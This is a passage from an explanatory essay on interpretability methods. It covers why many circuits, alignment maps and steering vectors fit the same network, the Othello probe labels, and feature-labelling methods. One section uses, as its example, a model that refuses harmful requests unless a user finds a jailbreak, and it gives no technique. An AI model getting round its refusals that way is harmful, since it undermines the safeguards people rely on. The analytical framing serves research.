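That example is artificial. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether trained networks behave the same way. They trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one. The task was XOR, which means answering 1 if two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The researchers considered only explanations made of logic gates, such as AND and OR.

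Méloux and colleagues searched in two ways, each matching an approach that researchers use. The first approach is to find a circuit, a part of the network that does the job alone, and then interpret its neurons. They tested each possible circuit by deleting everything outside it, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they then found every way to label the neurons with logic gates that fitted the activations. A circuit had 535.8 such labellings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

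An invented network with two hidden units shows how one set of activations can fit two sets of gates. The network answers 1 if its output is above 0.5.

| Inputs *a*, *b* | h₁ = a + b | h₂ = max(0, a + b − 0.5) | Output = 3h₁ − 4h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

We can read h₁ as "at least one input is 1" when its value is 1 or more, and h₂ as "both inputs are 1" only when its value is 1.5. The network then computes "at least one, but not both". We can also swap the labels, so that h₁ means "both inputs are 1" when it reaches 2 and h₂ means "at least one input is 1" when it reaches 0.5. Both readings fit all four input combinations.

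An intervention distinguishes them. If we run the network on 0, 1 but insert the h₁ from a run on 0, 0, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 0.5, so the output is −2 and the answer is 0. The first reading predicts this, because "at least one" has become false. The second predicts 1, because "at least one" is still true and "both" is false. The first reading also passes every other patch. Interventions therefore rule out some readings that observation does not, and most of the 45,543 explanations had not been tested this way.

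The second search did use interventions throughout. Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm and looked for ways to place it in the network, keeping only placements with an IIA of 100%. They counted 56 formulas that compute XOR within the network's depth but tested only two. They found 159 placements, including some for each formula, not counting those contained in a larger one.

If the same algorithm fits in two places, this may be harmless, because the network may do the same thing twice, as GPT-2 does with its backup heads. Two different algorithms that both fit are harder to reconcile, because they imply different intermediate steps in the network's computation.

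Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one perfect placement, and none had only one interpreted circuit. The figures from the first search are underestimates because Méloux and colleagues left out the largest circuits to keep the search manageable.

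When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations instead fell with each added task, up to about the fourth. A language model learns an enormous number of tasks, so it may be less ambiguous than these results suggest, but nobody could run the same exhaustive search on one. Méloux and colleagues also searched a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone that could each do those layers' part of the task.

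Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest explanation is enough to choose between explanations, because simplicity didn't single one out in their experiments, and they see little reason to reject a completely different account for having one extra neuron. They take more seriously the idea of accepting several explanations if each lets us predict and control the network. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world in different terms and predict the same results. But physicists have a proof that the two formulations agree everywhere, whereas two explanations of a network are known to agree only on the inputs and interventions that somebody has tried.

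### Any network, any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues restricted themselves to groups of neurons and logic gates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible alignment map. They proved that if a network solves a task, and we take any algorithm that solves the same task, some map makes every patching experiment come out as the algorithm predicts. The patches may combine values from any number of real runs. The proof rests on five assumptions:

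1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
3. From any layer, every possible answer can be reached by some choice of activation.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in the right order and at least one spare neuron per layer.
5. The network solves the task.

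These assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers (the design behind most language models) before training, if we ignore rounding. They concede that the third may fail in some models because certain words can never be the most likely next token, though this seems rare in practice.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time.

1. Since the inputs can be listed, so can all the activations that runs on those inputs produce. There are far more real numbers than items on any list, so we can choose a map under which each single number in the new list is different for every activation. Any one of those numbers then identifies the whole activation, much as a passport number identifies a person.
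2. We can now read every variable of the algorithm from its own number by looking up which input, and which earlier patches, led to it.
3. If nobody intervenes at this layer, mapping forwards and back returns the original activation, and the network carries on as before.
4. If somebody patches a variable, the new list contains numbers from different runs, a combination that no ordinary run produces. We haven't yet decided which activation such a combination should map back to, so we are free to choose.
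5. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network give the answer that the algorithm predicts. Tiny changes to that activation leave the answer the same, so there are more than enough suitable activations to give every combination one of its own.

The resulting map is a huge lookup table filled in with the algorithm's answers. It is reversible and passes every test, but we learn nothing from it about how the network works. Vladimir Georgiev's reading of Linear B had a similar weakness, since he could assign anything that didn't look Greek to an older language. Requiring patched activations to stay close to natural ones wouldn't help much. The network already has natural activations that lead to each answer the task requires, and we can choose points right beside them without affecting the argument.

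### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps from examples. They used a second, reversible neural network as the map and trained it to make patched runs agree with the algorithm.

In one task, a small network with three hidden layers compared two pairs of items, with each item given as four numbers instead of a picture. With a linear map, which here amounts to a rotation (possibly with a reflection), the algorithm that makes both comparisons separately fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse. With a powerful non-linear map, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. The linear results alone would have suggested that the network makes the comparisons early on. The researchers then used the most powerful map on an untrained network with random weights and still reached an IIA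 of over 80%.

The other task used Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. The models were given the same task as GPT-2 in the deletion experiments, with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and the algorithm answers with the other name. Patching that variable from a sentence in which the first person gives something should change the answer to "Kristi". Sutter and colleagues tested four model sizes, and only the two larger ones ever learned the task. With a non-linear map, the untrained models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100%.

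The theorem assumes that the network can solve the task, but the proof requires this only for runs in which nobody intervenes. In those runs the map must return the network's own activation, so the answer is right only if the network's own answer is right. In a patched run the map can supply whatever activation leads to the required name, even if the network could not have worked out the name itself. IIA counts only patched runs, so an untrained model can score 100% and still fail on every ordinary sentence. In that case the algorithm is not an abstraction of the model in the full sense. Researchers who report IIA should also report the network's ordinary accuracy, as Sutter and colleagues do, and an untrained network makes a good control.

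Not every algorithm fitted in practice. For the comparison task, they tried an algorithm that copies the first item and then does everything else in one step. Its IIA stayed around 50%, no better than guessing, with every kind of map. When they cut the training examples from 1.28 million to 1,000, the map reached over 99% on those examples, which suggests that it could memorise a small table but not the huge one the proof requires.

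### Newman's objection and Putnam's rock

Philosophers discussed this problem long before neural networks existed. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that perception tells us only about the structure of the physical world. We can know the pattern of relations among the hidden causes of our experiences, but not what those causes or relations are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that if Russell were right, we would know almost nothing about the physical world.

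Newman pointed out that a relation, in the logician's sense, can be any set of pairs. Suppose someone tells us that three hidden objects stand in some relation that puts them in order. Whatever the objects are, we can write their names in a column and call the relation "is higher in the column than". So we have learned only that there are three of them. In the same way, for any structure we choose, a large enough collection of things has that structure under some relation. Russell conceded the point in a letter. To say something substantial, he had to hold that we know at least some of the relations themselves, not just that such relations exist.

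The alignment map in the theorem corresponds to Newman's freely chosen relation, and the requirement that the network have room for the algorithm corresponds to his requirement about the number of objects. Saying that some map turns this network's activations into this algorithm is nearly as uninformative as saying that some relation orders these three objects. The claim becomes informative once we specify which maps are allowed.

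Hilary Putnam made a related argument about computers in 1988. In a simple example, a machine alternates between two states, A and B. Over six seconds, a rock's atoms are never arranged in quite the same way twice, so we can label its condition "A" in the first, third and fifth seconds and "B" in the others. Under these labels, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, and with other labels chosen the same way, it can go through the states of any program.

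David Chalmers answered that a computer must also be set up to do the right thing in situations that don't arise. A real machine in state A would have gone to a different state if someone had pressed a different key, but nothing guarantees this for the rock. He also required that separate parts of the system correspond to separate parts of the computation. These requirements rule out the rock, but Geiger and colleagues point out that they don't block Sutter and colleagues' theorem, which Geiger's group regards as an even stronger version of Putnam's argument. The map in the proof assigns each variable its own place and gives the right answer under every patch. Interventions provide much better evidence than the observation Putnam relied on, but they still don't rule out any explanation if the maps are unrestricted.

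### Which maps to allow

The usual restriction is to linear maps. A later layer begins by taking weighted sums of the numbers it receives, so it can easily use a variable that lies along a direction. If a variable takes a complicated calculation to extract, the network may never extract it. The restriction also deals with the second puzzle circuit, because no weighted sum of D1 and D2 is high whenever the faces match and low whenever they differ.

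However, the assumption that networks store variables linearly can be false. Small recurrent networks (which read a sequence one item at a time) can learn to repeat a list of symbols by storing each symbol as a direction and its position in the list as a length. Several symbols may share a direction at different lengths, like the layers of an onion. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored non-linearly in an ordinarily trained large language model, but most of the research they review looked only for linear ones. Sutter and colleagues consider this circular, because researchers can't find out how networks store information with a method that already assumes an answer.

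Another reply is to consider how complex the map has to be. Sutter and colleagues followed the largest of their Pythia models, with 410 million weights, through its training. The model began to learn the names task at around step 3,000. A non-linear map eight layers deep matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including the start. Maps with one or two layers matched it perfectly only later, and the linear map's score roughly followed the model's own performance, so the map had to compute less of the task as the model learned it.

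This looks like good evidence that the trained model contains something close to the variable and the untrained one doesn't. But it is hard to turn this into a rule, because nobody has a principled way to trade a map's simplicity against its IIA. A complicated map with an IIA of 100% may be better or worse than a simple one with 90%. Sutter and colleagues say that the linear result inclines them towards linear representation, but that they can't justify this formally. Researchers had the same argument about probes a few years earlier and never settled it.

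A more promising test is whether the map works on new cases. The main experiment tested the maps on new sentences that used names from the training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested them on new names, even a complex map failed on the untrained model. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. A map that is only a lookup table has no entry for a new name, but one that finds something the model itself computes should still work.

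The new cases have to differ enough from the training examples. In the comparison task, the researchers also tested on inputs the map had not seen, and an untrained network still got over 80%. Those inputs were random numbers drawn the same way as the training examples, which makes them much easier to generalize to than a new name. The result for new names comes from one model size and one layer.

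Geiger and colleagues base their own answer on prediction. They accept that the second puzzle circuit implements the original algorithm, because the strange map gives full control over the circuit, and they read the theorem partly as a recipe for obtaining such control. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. Researchers almost always want to know what a network will do with inputs they haven't tried, or after more training, not just how it handles one fixed list of inputs, and the task itself is often only vaguely defined. As evidence that the right variables help with such predictions, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict when a model would succeed on changed versions of a task. For instance, a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish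 lira.

This seems the strongest of the replies, because it tests the rival explanations where their predictions can differ. More than one may still pass. Researchers must also decide which inputs count as new instances of the same task, which requires already having some idea of what the task is.

### Steering vectors that point in different directions

Restricting explanations to linear structure does not make them unique either. Steering is a linear intervention that only adds a vector to an activation, but Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different vectors must have the same effect.

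The idea is easiest to see with an activation of just two numbers. If the later layers use only their sum, adding (2, 0) and adding (0, 2) do exactly the same thing, although the two vectors are at right angles. Adding (5, −3) does it too. In general, for a small push of strength α, the change in the output logits is approximately

change ≈ αJv

where *v* is the steering vector and *J* is a table of how strongly each logit responds to each number in the activation. If some vector *n* has no effect, so that Jn = 0, then

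J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and we can add any amount of *n* to *v* without changing the result. The directions with no effect make up what mathematicians call the null space of *J*. If it contains anything besides zero, behaviour can't tell us which of infinitely many vectors is the model's own direction for, say, politeness.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this by steering two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, at the middle layer. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they built a steering vector in the usual way, from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added random directions at right angles to the vector and had other language models score the outputs for the trait. They measured the difference with Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a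 *d* below 0.2 is negligible. Over ten random directions, *d* averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, and no trait exceeded 0.2 in either model.

They also compared this vector with the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For these pairs it ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, so the vectors pointed in quite different directions, but *d* was at most about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were largely opposite, and *d* was 0.19.

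The last result is striking enough to be suspicious. Two opposed vectors would also get similar scores if neither changed sentiment much, and *d* can't rule this out because here it compares the vectors with each other, not with an unsteered model. Differences were also larger in other tests. With 50 random directions instead of ten, the average *d* rose to between 0.24 and 0.29 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In a test across different kinds of prompt, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to unreliable scoring of those traits. They may be right, but unreliable scoring can also hide real differences.

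The changes in Qwen's logits are another reason for caution. Steering towards formality moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding an extra direction of the same length as the steering vector moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the figures were 113.1 and 118.2. The extra directions therefore changed Qwen's output about as much as the steering did, but in ways that didn't show up in the trait scores. The two interventions were equivalent only in their trait scores, which is a weaker equivalence than the proof describes.

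Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space by counting the directions in which activations vary. They found only about 60 such directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations. But later layers do not necessarily ignore the directions in which natural activations seldom vary. In Grant and colleagues' small network, no natural input activated the third unit, but steering did. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown that the directions in which activations seldom vary are the same as those that later layers ignore.

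Still, if a researcher's only evidence for calling a vector "politeness" is that adding it makes the output more polite, the same kind of evidence would support giving many other vectors that name. Someone who only wants politer output can ignore this, and Venkatesh and Kurapath agree that steering works. But it is a problem when researchers treat the vector as the model's concept of politeness, for example by measuring a new activation along it to predict how polite the output will be, because two vectors that steer equally well could give different measurements.

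### What an intervention entitles a researcher to claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think that many disputes of this kind come from claims stronger than the evidence for them. They sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, on which the first rung is about what goes together, the second about what happens if we change something, and the third about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests unless a user finds a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round the refusal.

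| Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal can be read off from this layer | Whether the model works out its refusals here |
| Does replacing the activation change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal in the conditions tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works against new jailbreaks |
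| For this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, which change would have produced a refusal? | This change would have produced a refusal in this run | Whether it would do so for other prompts |

In symbols, the second row compares the chance of refusal after the intervention, p(y | do(h := h̃)), with the ordinary chance, p(y). Ablation, patching and steering all provide evidence of this kind. So a patching result supports "changing this part changes the behaviour", but not "this is the circuit for the behaviour". The phrase "the circuit" implies that there is only one, whereas Méloux and colleagues found 85.

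In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims about model internals from 50 papers. About half of the claims used words, such as "encodes", that a reader could take to mean more than the method established. They add that some of this wording may be habit in the field.

The third rung of Pearl's ladder is easier to reach in a network than in medicine. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with the activation changed and see whether the model refuses, whereas a doctor can't go back and give the same patient a different drug. Joshi and colleagues object that a claim about a particular case also requires us to say what we are holding fixed. The objection is fair if the claim is that the model would have refused "if it had recognised the request as harmful". The rerun shows the effect of changing the activation, but we still need to know that this change amounts to recognising harm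 and nothing else.

Joshi and colleagues treat identifiability as relative to what an investigator can do. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look and weigh the same, and only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. Likewise, if every pair of texts in a study that differs in sentiment also differs in topic, no analysis of those texts can separate sentiment from topic. In such cases, the theory helps researchers identify which evidence is missing, and they can then look for texts that differ in only one of the two.

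Joshi and colleagues use the same reasoning against the pragmatic reply. Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, propose judging a method by how well it does on measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on such a task matters only if it rules out explanations that would pass the task but fail at the real goal. They mention probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which became unreliable when the inputs changed. They think the original data did not determine which features would still work on the new inputs.

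Not every purpose requires a unique explanation. Researchers can sort activations into two classes if they recover the variables up to any reversible linear mixing. To steer a network, they may need only the right group of dimensions, without knowing how the variables are arranged inside it. To edit a single piece of knowledge and leave the rest alone, they need the individual variable.

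## Where human concepts enter an intervention experiment

When several explanations can pass the same interventions, the conclusion depends heavily on which ones people think to test. The intervention itself is arithmetic, but people use concepts they already have to decide what to compare beforehand and how to interpret the result afterwards.

### One steering experiment, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model has a direction for formality.

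1. They write 50 pairs of prompts, each with a formal and a casual version of the same request.
2. They build a steering vector *v* from the two sets of prompts in the usual way, as the difference between the average activations.
3. They add *v* to the activations while the model answers new prompts.
4. They score the answers for formality, often by asking another language model.
5. If the scores go up, they call *v* the formality vector.

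The sums in steps 2 and 3 need no knowledge of language. Everywhere else the researcher supplies a concept, though at each point there is some way to do without it:

| Point of entry | What the researcher supplies | A way to leave it out | The cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | Texts sorted into formal and casual | Compare many answers that the model gives to one prompt | The answers may differ mainly in length or layout |
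| Candidate variable | The idea that formality is a single scale | Look for any direction with a large effect | Nobody knows what the direction tracks |
| Measure of success | A score for formality | Measure how far the output probabilities move | A large movement can be trivial |
| Reading of the output | The ability to tell formal English from casual | Let another model compare the outputs | That model got its concepts from text that people wrote |
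| Final label | The word "formality" | Give the direction a number | Nobody can predict from a number how the direction will respond to new text |

Human concepts enter patching at the same points. In the example with the Colosseum and the Louvre, the researcher chose two sentences about landmarks in different cities, chose the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" as the measure, and knew that the Colosseum is in Rome.

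A researcher can choose a concept and still end up testing something else. Suppose one number in the activation tracks formality and another tracks length, and the formal prompts happen to be longer. If the formal average is (4, 9) and the casual average is (1, 3), the vector is the difference, (3, 6), which is mostly length. Using pairs of equal length would fix this, but the researcher would first have to think of length. The measure can also mislead, because step 4 usually reports an average. Braun (2026) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that vectors that work on average have effects that vary from sample to sample and are unreliable for many behaviours.

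A more basic limit is that researchers only find what they look for. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* calls such searches "often confirmatory", since people who find vectors for honesty or politeness had set out to find them. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *SAEVerbalizer* about searching a sparse autoencoder for features that match a predefined concept. Such a search depends on human hypotheses and can't explain every feature in the autoencoder.

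### Black and white, or mine and yours

A network trained on the board game Othello shows what happens when researchers choose a slightly wrong variable. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they flip the trapped discs to their colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received only the list of moves, each as one of 60 arbitrary tokens, with no board, colours or rules. It learned to predict a legal next move 99.99% of the time. To test whether the model tracked the board, they trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty.

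Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than their 26.7% on an untrained network. Non-linear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

They then tested this by intervention, adjusting the activations until the non-linear probe classified one disc as the other colour. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as errors. The average number of errors per position was 2.68 without the intervention and 0.12 with it. Errors fell even on boards that no legal game could reach, from 2.59 to 0.06.

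A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, their probes asked whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe now read the board almost perfectly. These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

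| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Not tried | 0.4% |

A little algebra explains the difference. Write *s* = 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and *s* = −1 for an opponent's disc. Write *t* = 1 when black is about to move and *t* = −1 when white is. A disc is black when the two agree:

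colour = s × t

The colour is the product of *s* and *t*. No weighted sum of the two equals that product, so a linear probe can't recover the colour, but a non-linear probe can learn to multiply them. The non-linearity that Li and colleagues found came from converting the network's variable into their own.

The interventions had not exposed the mistake because they worked with both sets of labels. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the activations and got 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the older method. In any single position, the player to move is fixed, so turning a black disc white is the same edit as switching it between "mine" and "yours".

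To test whether a direction stands for "black" or "mine", a researcher could take the direction that makes a square black when black is about to move, and add it when white is about to move. The square should become black again if the direction stands for "black", and white if it stands for "mine". The method that Nanda and colleagues used partly performs this test already, because it adds the same direction regardless of whose turn it is. They also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. But nobody could have designed the test without first thinking of "mine" as a possible label.

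The label "black" led to a wrong conclusion about how the network stores the board, though it was not exactly false, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out the colour. The flexible probe masked the error by doing the missing multiplication itself, much as the powerful alignment maps in the previous section could supply an algorithm that the network lacked.

"Mine and yours" is also an incomplete description of the network. Nanda and colleagues thought of testing for discs that the latest move had turned over, and found a direction for those as well. Subtracting that direction cut errors from 1.69 to 0.49 per position. From about the middle of the game, the network often determined the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be read off, so it probably has another way of finding moves when few empty squares remain.

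Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give a reason to think the researchers could not have done without a candidate variable. On their definition, a network contains a model of the world if a simple function of its activations agrees with a simple function of the world. In the Othello case, the function of the world gives the position on the board. In an earlier network that learned to predict the text of Amazon reviews, one neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The function of the world in that case was a human reader's judgement of the reviewer's mood. As with alignment maps, the claim has content only if the definition restricts the functions. This definition allows only functions that people can understand, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg admit that this restriction is vague.

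### The Donkey Kong transistor

The measure of success can also lead researchers to label a component with the wrong concept. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor from the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Their simulation of the chip was accurate enough to run old video games, and it let them record every transistor and remove any of them.

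In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording chose three games as a chip's "behaviours": *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They deleted the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Of these deletions, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 385 stopped only one or two. A neuroscientist might conclude that a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* was specialised for that game.

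Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to circuits with simple jobs, such as adding two numbers, and none of them is specialised for a game. Suppose that one transistor matters only when an addition carries a digit into a certain column, and that *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that needs such an addition to start. Deleting the transistor would then stop only *Donkey Kong*, but it would still be wrong to label it a *Donkey Kong* transistor, because a fourth game that needs the same addition would also fail to start.

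The experiment could only describe the chip's parts in terms of the researchers' own list of behaviours, which did not include "carries a digit". Jonas and Kording think the deletions would have been more informative if they had been able to isolate one function, perhaps by making the chip perform the same mathematical operation at every step. That seems right, but the experimenter would already have to suspect that the chip does arithmetic.

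Even if single transistors are the wrong units to study, Jonas and Kording doubt that larger units would be enough. Deleting the whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they regard knowing where a function sits as only a first step towards understanding it. Their argument applies quite directly to language models. A researcher who tests a component only for its effects on politeness, sentiment and truthfulness may well call it a "politeness neuron", whatever it actually does.

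### Labels from inputs and labels from effects

Instead of starting from a short list of behaviours, researchers can start from a feature and look for what activates it. They usually collect the texts on which the feature is most active and have a language model summarise what those texts have in common. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimated that their version of this procedure could label a million features for $200. But the procedure involves no intervention, so the label describes only what activates the feature and omits the other half of its causal role, its effects.

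Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared it with two ways of labelling a feature by its effects:

- Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction by the table that the model uses to turn its final activation into logits. The result is a score for every token, and an explainer model writes a label from the 50 highest and 50 lowest.
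- Token change is an intervention. The researchers fix the feature at a high value while the model reads 32 random snippets of text, and the explainer writes a label from the tokens whose logits changed most.

The researchers tested every label twice. In the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers strengthened the feature while the model being studied wrote text, then did the same with two other features picked at random. A judge model read all three sets of text and picked the one that best matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

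Each kind of label did better on the test that matched the evidence it was made from. For features from one part of Gemma-2, a small Google model, labels from activating texts passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for vocabulary projection and 54.9% for token change. For neurons in a Llama model, labels from activating texts passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% and 74% for the two output-based methods.

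Combining the evidence usually did best on both tests. For Gemma-2 the combined labels beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points. One of the paper's examples shows why. A feature was active on sentences about competition in business and finance, and strengthening it made the model write about war. Each description is accurate, but only together do they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests:

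| How the two labels were related | Share of features |
|---|---|
| They were similar | 41% |
| They described different aspects that made sense together | 23% |
| The output label was a more general version of the input label | 23% |
| They had no clear connection | 13% |

Part of the gain may come from the length of the combined descriptions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that a longer description does well on the input test because the sentences written from it are more likely to contain at least one word that activates the feature. The one method that beat the combinations on that test generated several labels for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activity. But length alone would hardly explain why two kinds of evidence led to such different labels for the same feature. The state described earlier, which responded to smoke and produced warnings, seemed to have two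 equally good names, and in practice it may be best to put both in the label.

People also choose the collection of texts used as inputs. In some sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2, up to 29% of the features were "dead", meaning no text in the collection activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output-based labels and tokens to write new prompts, which activated 62% of the dead features they tried in one part of the model but only 9% in another. Most of the features that these prompts activated needed only a start marker and a single token. They had looked meaningless because the collection didn't contain text that would activate them.

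Some features are much easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model write words to do with reputation, but no simple description of the texts that activate it. To score labels of this kind, they let a second model read text written with and without the intervention, and measured how much more likely it then found the label:

score = average of log p(label | altered text) − average of log p(label | ordinary text)

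If the altered text raises the label's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the difference in log probability is ln 10, or about 2.3. The comparison includes only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one word forever, and that output is easy to label but gives little information about the feature.

Researchers can also miss a feature's meaning if they assume that only the inputs that activate it count as examples. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) examines neurons in image classifiers that become more active when something is absent. A network may recognise an Irish setter partly because the picture contains no spaniel's snout. The pictures that activate such a neuron most will never show the snout, so a person looking through them has no reason to think of it. Hesse and colleagues suggest also looking for the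 inputs that reduce the neuron's activity most. This is a small change to the method, but it depended on someone having the idea that an absence can be informative.

A recent method from Anthropic does without the explainer model as well. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a "Jacobian lens", which labels an activation with the words it tends to make the model say, now or later. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one layer changes when we nudge each number in another. The researchers average these tables over a thousand prompts, so the lens reflects what an activation usually leads to rather than its use in one sentence. They apply the average table to an activation and convert the result into a ranked list of tokens. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in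 neither the prompt nor the answer.

With the lens, nobody picks contrasting prompts or proposes a variable, but in its basic form it can produce only labels that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. People understand those tokens because they come from human languages. The labels Gur-Arieh and colleagues draw from outputs have the same limit, and they warn that such labels might entirely miss a feature that tracks a word's position in a text. For a network trained on the calls of an unknown animal, the same calculation would give a ranked list of calls.

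### Searching for directions without labels

The most thorough way to keep human concepts out is to choose directions purely by the size of their effect. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a post from 2024, Andrew Mack described a search that starts from a single prompt. It looks for a vector θ of fixed length *R* which, when added at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible:

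maximise ‖F(h + θ) − F(h)‖, with ‖θ‖ = R

Here *h* is the early activation and *F* stands for the layers in between. To get more vectors, the researcher repeats the search and requires each new vector to be at right angles to those already found. The formula doesn't refer to honesty, politeness or any other concept.

The search found vectors that changed the model's behaviour in recognisable ways. In the post's discussion, Mack pointed out that random vectors of the same length usually made the model rephrase its answer, if they did anything. The successful vectors must therefore depend on something about the network's structure. They may still push the network into states it would never normally enter, since the formula rewards any large change.

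Here too, many different vectors can have the same effect. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* took a vector from this search that made a model write code, then looked for others at right angles to it that did the same, and found more than 800.

Later work made the search require much less computation. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand replace *F* with its Jacobian *J*, so that a small vector θ changes the later layer by approximately *J*θ. They then find the direction that *J* stretches most by starting with a random vector and repeatedly multiplying it by *J*, multiplying the result by the transpose of *J*, and rescaling.

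If *J* triples the first number in an activation and leaves the second alone, each round multiplies the first number by 9 and doesn't change the second. Starting from (1, 1), the vector becomes (9, 1), then (81, 1), and after a few rounds it points almost exactly along the first axis, the direction with the largest effect. In a language model the procedure takes about 15 runs for each pair of layers, which is few enough to search all the pairs. On seven sets of test questions, Ayyub and Strand found that both this method and Mack's steered a model more strongly than vectors built from contrasting prompts.

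Such a search produces a long list of directions, and someone then has to find out what they do. *Power Steering*, a longer account of the same method, describes a search on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The prompt gave some worked examples and then asked for *a* × *b*, where *a* = 5 + 6 and *b* = 2 + 7. The model usually copied the pattern of the examples and guessed, and was right about 6% of the time. The search covered 378 pairs of layers. The best vector it found made the model write out *a* = 11, *b* = 9 and *a* × *b* = 99, and raised its accuracy on similar problems to 90%.

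This is an impressive result for a search that had no examples of good reasoning to work from. But human concepts came in at several points:

- The researcher picked a prompt on which the model had an ability it wasn't using. The method works best on such prompts, or on ones where the model is torn between two kinds of answer. On open-ended writing it mostly changed style and formatting.
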